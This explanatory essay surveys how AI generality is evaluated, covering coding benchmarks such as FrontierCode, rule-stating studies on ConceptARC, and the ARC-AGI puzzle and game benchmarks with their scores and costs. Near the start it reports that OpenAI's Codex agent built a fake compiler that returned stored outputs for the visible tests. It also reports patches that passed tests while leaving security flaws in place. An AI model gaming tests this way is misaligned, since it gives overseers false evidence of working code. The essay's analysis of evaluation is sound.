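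In one project, OpenAI's Codex agent had to build a compiler, which translates programs written in C into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognised each test program and returned its saved output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent was at least partly to blame for the final result, because it kept the version with the higher visible score and discarded the real compiler.

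Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. This is close to what the first section called local heuristics. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

They call the difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", which implies that the agent gamed the tests. That seems too strong as a general label, because an unfinished program written without gaming the tests will also score lower on the hidden tests, as the genuine compiler did. Combining features is harder than implementing them separately. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the database gap shrank from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25. The gap is better read as a measure of how much worse a program does on cases its author could not see, whatever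 the reason.

### When the shorter program is worse

The fake compiler was also less than half as long as the real one, so an evaluator who preferred short code would have chosen the wrong program. Length is informative only relative to the range of inputs a program handles, and 2,900 lines is a lot for a few dozen inputs.

A program can also be short because it calls code stored elsewhere. A one-line program that calls a published Roman numeral library is shorter than the greedy rule, but the library now contains the rule. Grünwald's point that description length depends on the language applies here, because a library in effect extends the language. The evaluator has to either include the library's code in the program's length or ban the library.

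Some of the extra lines in good software are useful. The greedy program returns an empty string for 0 and for negative numbers, and a careful programmer would add a check that rejects them. Some subjects, such as sales tax rates and the dates of public holidays, have no short rule and are largely lists, so it is right to store them in a table. When speed matters more than space, programmers also store answers they could calculate.

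### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A program's *maintainers*, who decide which changes enter the project, usually know best what it will have to cope with later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, based on maintainers' judgement. Maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them reject a change. A solution that fails any of these blocking criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

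Many criteria are ordinary tests. Others check the system's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model grades some qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

One task shows how a maintainer can anticipate a change request. The system has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The helper writes to the same stream, so the user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the helper to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. No test of the program's current behaviour can detect this, and the maintainer made it a reason for rejection.

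Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. The table gives each model's score at its best reasoning setting.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
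| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These figures don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would accept. That share must be at least as high as the score, because an acceptable change can still lose marks on minor criteria.

The eight models scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and within 28 points on version 2.0. For version 2.0, Cognition put more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that a programmer should infer without being told. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough programmer fixes both. This is close to the difference between a rule and a list, since someone who understands the cause of a bug knows where else to look. But the tasks also became larger,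 so thoroughness may not explain all of the extra spread.

Security repairs show the same weakness. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in real software. The models often blocked only some of the possible attack routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six difficult flaws are too few to estimate how often this happens in general.

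FrontierCode is the best available measure of whether AI-written code would survive in a real project, but it also measures things other than generality. A change can fail because it touches too many files or doesn't follow the project's style, faults that have little to do with missing concepts. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't inspect them. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, so a model that has memorised the original change may still lose marks.

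### Scoring the rule a model states

Most answers aren't programs, but an evaluator can ask for the rule as well as the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

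In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the row. Claude Sonnet 4 received the colours as numbers, and its rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the colours could make the rule fail.

| Solver | Right answers | Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
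|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

Judged on answers alone, o3 did slightly better than people, but its rules suggest that more than a quarter of its successes might not carry over to a new version of the puzzle.

The human figure is less certain than it looks. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the stated rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those answers out raises the human share of unintended rules only to about 9%, but if all of them had relied on unintended rules, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also worked from pictures while the models worked from numbers, so people had no colour codes to sort. When the models worked from pictures, the pattern reversed. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the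 right grid for only 29.2%, so its score understated how often it had worked out the rule.

A model may not use the rule it states to reach its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This is some evidence that models use their stated rules, but the two would also match if a model found the answer another way and then produced a rule to fit it. The stated rules also often changed between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56% of cases.

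Using more test grids for each puzzle helps check a model's solution without relying on its explanation. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind, each with ten test grids. The best openly available model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

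If a model had the complete rule for some puzzles and nothing for the others, those two figures would be about equal. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right on only 1% of puzzles. The result lies in between, so the models apparently had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a less consistent method for many others. Slips explain part of the gap between the two figures, because a model that had the rule for every puzzle but made a mistake on one grid in ten would complete only 35% of them.

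An evaluator can also ask for the rule as a program and run it on the test grids instead of scoring the model's own answers. This guarantees that the stated rule produced the score. The checks used for Roman numerals also apply to the program.

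## Testing on puzzles whose rules are new

A system could have learned the greedy rule for Roman numerals from a textbook, so writing a general program doesn't show that it can work out a rule it hasn't seen before. Testing that requires problems that each have their own new rule, shown only through a few examples.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet proposed a test of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), along with a definition of what it should measure. He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks for the experience and built-in knowledge it uses. The built-in knowledge, or *priors*, is whatever the system knows before it starts on a task. *Experience* is the information it takes in while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task departs from what the system has practised.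 Leaving out some weights, each task on which a system reaches a given level of skill counts for

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks.

The full addition table scores zero even though it answers every three-digit sum correctly, because it has stored every question and the generalisation difficulty is therefore zero. Sutskever's two students reach similar skill, but the one who practised for 10,000 hours has a much larger denominator.

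Chollet expresses these quantities in terms of description length, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system. An evaluator can still hold priors and experience roughly constant across systems and compare their resulting skill. The definition also leaves out usefulness, since a model that has learned tax law from a million examples is more useful to an accountant than one that could learn it from ten but hasn't yet learned it.

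### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ConceptARC puzzles described earlier copy its format. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each puzzle has two or more example pairs of grids, usually three. A grid can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has two attempts to get every cell of the answer right.

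The puzzles require only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the idea of an object, simple spatial relations and small-number arithmetic. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four. Relying only on it is meant to hold priors constant. To keep relevant experience small, every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on one should not supply the answer to another.

Here is a small puzzle in the same style, with 0 for a blank cell and other digits for colours. Each example shows the input on the left and the output on the right.

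```
First example          Second example         Test input
0 2 0 0   0 0 0 0      0 1 0 0   0 0 0 0      6 0 0 0 8
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0      0 0 2 0 0
0 0 0 3   0 0 0 0      0 4 0 0   0 1 0 0      6 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0   0 2 0 3      0 0 0 3   0 4 0 3      0 0 0 0 7

0 0 2 0 0
```

The first example suggests that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. The second rules that out, because colour 1 stops on top of colour 4. Most people will see objects falling until they hit the floor or another object. The fourth row of the test grid should therefore become 6 0 2 0 8 and the fifth 6 0 2 0 7, with the rows above blank.

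A Python program can apply this rule to each column with `sorted(column, key=bool)`, which moves the blanks to the top and keeps the colours in their original order. `sorted(column)`, which puts the digits in ascending order, also fits both examples, but on the test grid it places 7 above 8, which is wrong. The wrong program is shorter because Python sorts numbers in ascending order by default. Someone looking at colours would be unlikely to think of sorting them by number.

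The puzzle is at fault here because it lacks an example with a larger digit on top. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, guarded against this when they generated puzzles by computer. They kept a puzzle only if each of its closest rival rules failed on at least two of the six pairs and none of 12 shortcut programs solved it.

ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, keeps the format but uses more complex rules. Models of the time scored much lower on it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.8% on the first version and 1.3% on the second, according to *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026). Besides its public puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private ones, which the organisers send to commercial models, and 120 private ones, which they use to judge an annual contest on the website Kaggle. Contest entries run without internet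 access on four modest graphics processors (GPUs) and have 12 hours for all 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes each.

### Scores and what they cost

In the first public contest, in 2020, no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. Symbolic programs dominated the early years, and *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes their usual method as a clever but exhaustive listing of short programs. This is search with checking, since each short program can be tested against the example pairs.

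Language models made the search much better informed. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He announced the result in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% at $200 a puzzle, according to Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. Berman's own system later scored slightly higher for $8.42 a puzzle. It has a model write candidate rules in English, tests them on the examples and uses the results to write better ones. Pang built a cheaper system that writes Python and saves useful code in a library for reuse. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives its estimated cost as $2.56 a puzzle.

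NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-2. Its system relied on *test-time training*, in which a model keeps training on the example pairs of each new puzzle before it answers. The organisers also tested commercial models outside the contest, with no three-minute limit. They verified a harness by the startup Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro refine its solutions in a loop. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result of the commercial models without such a harness.

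| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $200 |
| Berman's system | ARC-AGI-1 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang's system | ARC-AGI-1 | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq's harness added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38, a gain of about 4.4 points for each doubling of cost. The 54% score therefore reflects Gemini 3 Pro plus a lot of repeated work. But the price of a given score fell quickly as the models improved. Later that December, Poetiq reached 75% for under $8 a puzzle with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score was on the public puzzles, which a model could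 have seen in training, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 54%.

A system can use far more reasoning on a puzzle than the puzzle requires. Chollet and colleagues describe one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. To find out how much reasoning a system needs, an evaluator has to lower its reasoning budget until the score drops.

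The costs in the table also leave out training. NVARC's 20 cents doesn't include the cost of training on the 3.26 million samples that Nguyen and Trinh say it used, many of them rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies. The table therefore shows each system's skill but not how much of what Chollet calls experience went into it.

### Very small networks

Some researchers tried to reduce the experience to almost nothing. The best known of their systems is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters, compared with about four billion for NVARC's main model. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The network keeps a draft answer and numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Every round uses the same small network, so the model can do more computation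 without more parameters.

But the network uses a puzzle's examples during training, not when it answers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that networks of this type train on the example pairs of the test puzzles, and that a learned label for each puzzle stores the information they need about its rule. This is fair, because every solver may study the examples and the test answers stay hidden, but the network has to train again before it can attempt a new puzzle.

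Recursion may not be the main reason for the Tiny Recursive Model's results. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the standard design for language models, from scratch in an hour and a half and got almost the same score. Vakde's network, which also trained on the examples from the test puzzles, scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, again close to the Tiny Recursive Model. Vakde notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, which may be why both networks do much better on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2.

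CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu, starts a new network with random parameters for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. Training takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the trained network then produces the answer. With 76,000 parameters, CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

It does this by looking for a short description of the puzzle. Imagine sending the puzzle to a friend who must rebuild it exactly. You send a network, a string of numbers for the network to turn into grids, and a list of corrections for the cells it gets wrong. Training reduces the total

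cost of the network + cost of the numbers + cost of the corrections.

This is Grünwald's L(H) + L(D|H), where the first two bit counts make up L(H), the description of the hypothesis, and the third is L(D|H), the description of the data given the hypothesis. The numbers take more bits to describe the further they depart from random noise, and a penalty on the network's parameters discourages needless complexity. If the network gives the correct colour of a cell a probability of p, correcting that cell needs log2(1/p) bits, which is 3.3 bits when p is 10% and about 0.01 bits when p is 99%.

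The falling-objects puzzle has 89 known cells, 64 in the examples and 25 in the test input. Encoding them would take 296 bits if all ten colours were equally likely. The 32 cells in the example outputs account for 106 of those bits, and a network that has learned the rule can save nearly all of them, because the outputs then follow from the inputs. The test output isn't known, so it adds no bits. The network fills it in using its description of the puzzle, and the answer is right if that description contains the right rule.

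CompressARC gradually adjusts its parameters to shorten the description, whereas ordinary program search tries one candidate after another. It can't have stored any other puzzles, so its 20% score is unusually clean evidence that a system can form rules from a few examples. However, Liao and Gu did supply some of the priors, by building the network so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours makes no difference. This network can't express the rule that sorts digits, because it can't represent one colour as greater than another.

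A system can also find compact rules by plain search, without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which evolves programs and keeps those that compress the examples best. Hand-written pattern matchers for core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.3%) at $0.000035 each. The search produces the compact rule, so the two are not opposites here. The system also required substantial human engineering, which a record of the cost alone would leave out.

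Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, which they take as evidence that the combination beats either part. The margin over NVARC's released model is only 2.5 points. Nguyen and Trinh found that this model averages 29.0% and that scores from identical runs typically differ from their average by about two points.

### Was AI reasoning limited by knowledge?

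In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues argued that the performance of the best AI reasoning systems was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning how well the training data represents a task's domain. They said that AI could reliably automate a task if the training data covered its domain and the answers were checkable, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way.

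If this is right, hiding the test puzzles gives less protection than it seems to, because the hidden puzzles come from the same designers and follow the same conventions as the public ones. A model trained on enough public material could do well on the hidden puzzles without having seen any of them, but do badly on puzzles of a different design.

The evidence came from the organisers' tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt gave the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC's displays use for those digits. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC material is well represented in the model's training data. They couldn't tell whether Google had included it on purpose, or how much it helped.

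The colour names are convincing evidence of exposure, but much weaker evidence that exposure produced the right answers, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't tell anyone what to do with the green cells. A perturbation test that replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, or swapped 3 and 6 throughout each puzzle, could show whether the right answers depend on that exposure.

The broader claim is harder to test because nobody has measured knowledge coverage separately from success. If a model solves a puzzle, someone can always say that its training must have covered the domain. To avoid this circular reasoning, an evaluator would have to estimate coverage first and then predict the score from it.

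Nguyen and Trinh came closer to an experiment by adding training puzzles. Further training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised the average score of NVARC's released model from 29.0% to 31.7%. Adding up to 95,993 synthetic puzzles, built from 12,000 different rules, brought no further improvement. Covering more rules therefore didn't help in itself, though the synthetic puzzles were also unlike ARC in other ways. For example, the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the synthetic pairs, against 70% in the public evaluation set.

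They got a much larger gain from a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons at length before it answers. Its score rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, mostly because they changed how they ran it. They gave every test grid one long attempt before starting a second attempt on any, and had the model write a program after each answer and check it against the examples. Within the contest's time limit, the difficulty of finishing and checking its reasoning limited this model more than a shortage of ARC-like training puzzles did.

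### The 2026 winners

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the December 2026 contest results, the target set in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. With 120 puzzles, that score has a margin of error of about five points either way, far less than the increase from the previous year's 24.03%.

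The hardware and the time limit were the same in both years. Contestants found ways to get more reasoning out of the same machines, but nobody could raise their score by spending $31 on computing per puzzle. More brute force at test time is therefore a poor explanation for most of the rise. The remaining explanations are better models, more or better training data, and better engineering.

Chen's score alone doesn't show whether the system forms new rules or selects from a large stock of familiar ones. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes how it works. Faisal credits the year's progress in general to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time, which could describe either kind of system. The winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can test which kind they are by retraining them on less data or recolouring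 the puzzles.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly placed entry, which scored 87.22% on the semi-private puzzles used for the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, work separately on a puzzle, writing and testing programs that might transform the grids. A further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. To fit the model onto the contest machine, Frieder removed parts of it and stored the rest at lower precision.

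This is search guided by concepts, with the examples as the verifier. Greenblatt had already used program writing in 2024, so that part was not new. An earlier attempt on ARC-AGI-2 by Trelis, described in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, scored 1.67% after three months of work. A verifier can select a good program only if the model proposes one, so much of the improvement must come from better proposals.

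Engineering around the model also mattered a great deal. Nguyen and Trinh used the same model on the same type of machine, with a tool that checked its programs, and reached 56.67%. Frieder, who also used further training, including reinforcement learning, scored 30 points higher and attributes the result to many complementary choices. Neither study shows how much of the base model's skill at these puzzles came from ARC material in its training data.

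Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That beats NVARC's winning score with about a fiftieth of the parameters, and the model can't have learned ARC's conventions from web text. But its training could still have involved a lot of data, such as millions of synthetic puzzles.

In January, Chollet and colleagues predicted that reaching the target accuracy was mainly a matter of engineering, while closing the gap in efficiency would take new science. Contestants reached the target in under a year, within the contest's limits on computing, which bears out the first part of the prediction. The second part was too pessimistic if efficiency means computing per puzzle. But efficiency can also mean learning from as little experience as a person needs, and nobody has yet shown that the winners come close to that.

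### Human scores, pictures and synthetic puzzles

Comparisons with people depend heavily on which human score is used. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. On that basis, Chollet and colleagues state that people can solve 100% of the benchmark. If ten people had tried each puzzle and only two had solved it, that figure would still be 100%, but the average person would have scored 20%. The organisers also selected puzzles partly by whether at least two people had solved them. The choice of human score explains how The Decoder could describe a score of 75% as well beyond human level while IntuitionLabs, citing the 100% figure, wrote that all AI systems still fell short.

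The organisers mainly use their figure to show that the puzzles need no special training, and it does support that. It can't show whether a model is better than a typical person. To compare the two, an evaluator needs the average score of people who each try the same puzzles, with the same two attempts and a recorded time.

Another complaint is that people see coloured pictures while most models receive rows of digits. Falling objects are much easier to recognise in a picture than in a list of numbers, so a model might fail because it can't process the grid properly. Hu and colleagues responded by treating ARC as an image-processing problem. According to arxiviq's *ARC is a vision problem*, they placed each grid on a larger canvas and trained their model to treat a rule as the same at any size or position.

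The format can't have been a fundamental barrier, since language models now solve most of the puzzles. Pictures don't always help them, as o3's results on ConceptARC showed. Digits give a model some advantages, because it can count them exactly and pass them straight to a program. But the difference in format makes it hard to compare a model's errors with a person's, as with the rule that sorted colour codes.

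The most serious objection is that developers train on synthetic puzzles on a huge scale, although ARC is meant to be a test that nobody can prepare for. NVARC used millions of samples, and *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another contest system trained on more than 2.3 million generated puzzles. If a generator produces enough rules, some will match the hidden ones or come very close, and the test will then reward systems for having covered those rules in training.

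Nguyen and Trinh's failed attempts to improve on real puzzles show that a generator has to produce the right kinds of rule, not just many puzzles, and its author has to think of those rules. A model trained on millions of puzzles must still work out which rule a new one follows, or how to combine several rules. That is a real skill, but a narrower one than forming a rule from core knowledge alone.

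Chollet's definition already covers this case, because it counts practice puzzles as experience, which goes in the denominator. A person needs no ARC practice and about three examples per puzzle. A contest score doesn't account for practice, so a report should state how many real and synthetic puzzles the system trained on and who designed the generator. If an evaluator can retrain the system, it is better still to plot the score against the number of practice puzzles.

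ARC-AGI-2's last contest is over. Faisal reports that the organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones. In the meantime, the organisers have turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the solver gets no worked examples and has to discover the rules by playing.

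## Measuring how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game

An ARC-AGI-3 game opens with a picture and no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The picture is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of these games: 25 public games that show the format, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 private games for the annual contest. The semi-private and private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

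Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, everyday symbols and anything that resembles an existing video game.

They also took two precautions against brute force. They required every level after the first to stay unsolved through a million steps of random play. To stop one stored trick from covering much of the set, they again used description length, comparing games by the length of the programs that solve them. They treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

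A search-based entry, StochasticGoose, still won the pilot contest in the summer of 2025. It used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The foundation describes the top two entries as exploring as much of each game as they could so that they might come across a win.

### Counting actions

The benchmark's score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a first-time human player takes. Its name is relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rules. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system finishes it in a actions, then

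level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An unfinished level scores zero. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game score is the weighted average of the level scores. It can't be higher than the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average over all games. (The foundation's technical paper prints the formula with the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

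Suppose a game has three levels, so the weights add up to 6.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 1.92 |

The system scores 3.57 / 6, or 59.5%. If it had never finished level 3, it would have scored 1.65 / 6, or 27.5%. A system that earned the full 1.15 on each of the first two levels but did not finish level 3 would average 57.5%, which the limit would reduce to 50%.

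Because the ratio of human actions to system actions is squared, a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1% for the level. Blind search therefore scores almost nothing even when it succeeds. The measure is close to what Chollet calls skill-acquisition efficiency, with actions as the measure of experience, but it counts only the experience a system gains inside the game, not its training.

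Reasoning, tool calls and simulations also don't count as actions, so a system that has written an accurate copy of a game can try a million sequences of moves in the copy and then play the best one. This is still search, but the system can only do it once it has worked out the rules.

In its official tests, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which can distort the result. The foundation considers the effect negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a stopped model also gets no credit for later levels. In the example, a system that took 60 actions to finish level 1 and then matched the human baseline on the other two would score about 84% without the limit and zero with it.

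### Who sets the human baseline

About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, with one attempt each. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. The original baseline was stricter because it used the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest possible number of actions unreachable, and that under the stricter baseline, this one choice could dominate a player's score. Switching to the median and raising the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15 together added about half a point to scores.

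People who got stuck on a level have no effect on its baseline, so a score of 100% means finishing every level about as fast as the typical person who finished it. The typical person doesn't finish every level. In the human replays that ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players completed r11l, but only two of 14 completed bp35. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, the same standard used for ARC-AGI-2.

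The forum commenter momom2 complains that the metric is nearly a yes-or-no measure, because it harshly penalises play below the human level and doesn't show how far a system exceeds that level. The first point seems overstated, since a system that takes 10% more actions than the baseline still gets 83% for the level. The second is right, since two systems can both score close to 100% even when one needs far fewer actions than the other.

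### A level won on the wrong theory

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to see how the two models were failing. They had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common types of failure.

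The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not the rule behind it. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the pattern shown in the corner.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves testing ideas from Breakout.

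In the third type, the model won a level without learning the game. Opus finished level 1 of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported the character it was controlling. Level 1 could be won despite this mistake, but level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them into place. Opus instead inferred that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

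Under the scoring formula, this lucky win earned Opus only 2.04% of the game score. Level 1 can contribute at most 3.6%, because the game has seven levels. Opus's reasoning record shows it using the false theory before and after the win. Its failure on level 2 is weaker evidence of a misunderstanding, because five of the ten people who tried ka59 also got no further than level 1. An evaluator could catch a false theory sooner by asking the system, after each level, to predict the result of a few moves it hasn't tried.

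ARC Prize sums up the difference between the two models as "wrong compression" for Opus and "failure to compress" for GPT-5.5. Compressing here means replacing a long record of observations with a short rule that accounts for them. Opus adopted a short rule early and kept using it as exceptions accumulated. GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but didn't settle on it. In the game ar25, it identified the central mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

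In Grünwald's terms, Opus had a small L(H), the length of the rule's description, and a large L(D|H), the length needed to describe everything the rule got wrong. GPT-5.5 had no settled rule, so it still needed nearly the whole record. Both scored under half a percent, so this difference could not be seen in their scores. The distinction is useful because a system like Opus has to drop a theory when its predictions fail, while a system like GPT-5.5 has to pick a theory and test it.

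### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.50%. By December a model had scored 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The September scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal.

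| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, so the ranking depends on which results are compared.

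OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the benchmark as saturated at 99.9%. Many people compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a gain of 55 points in about two months.

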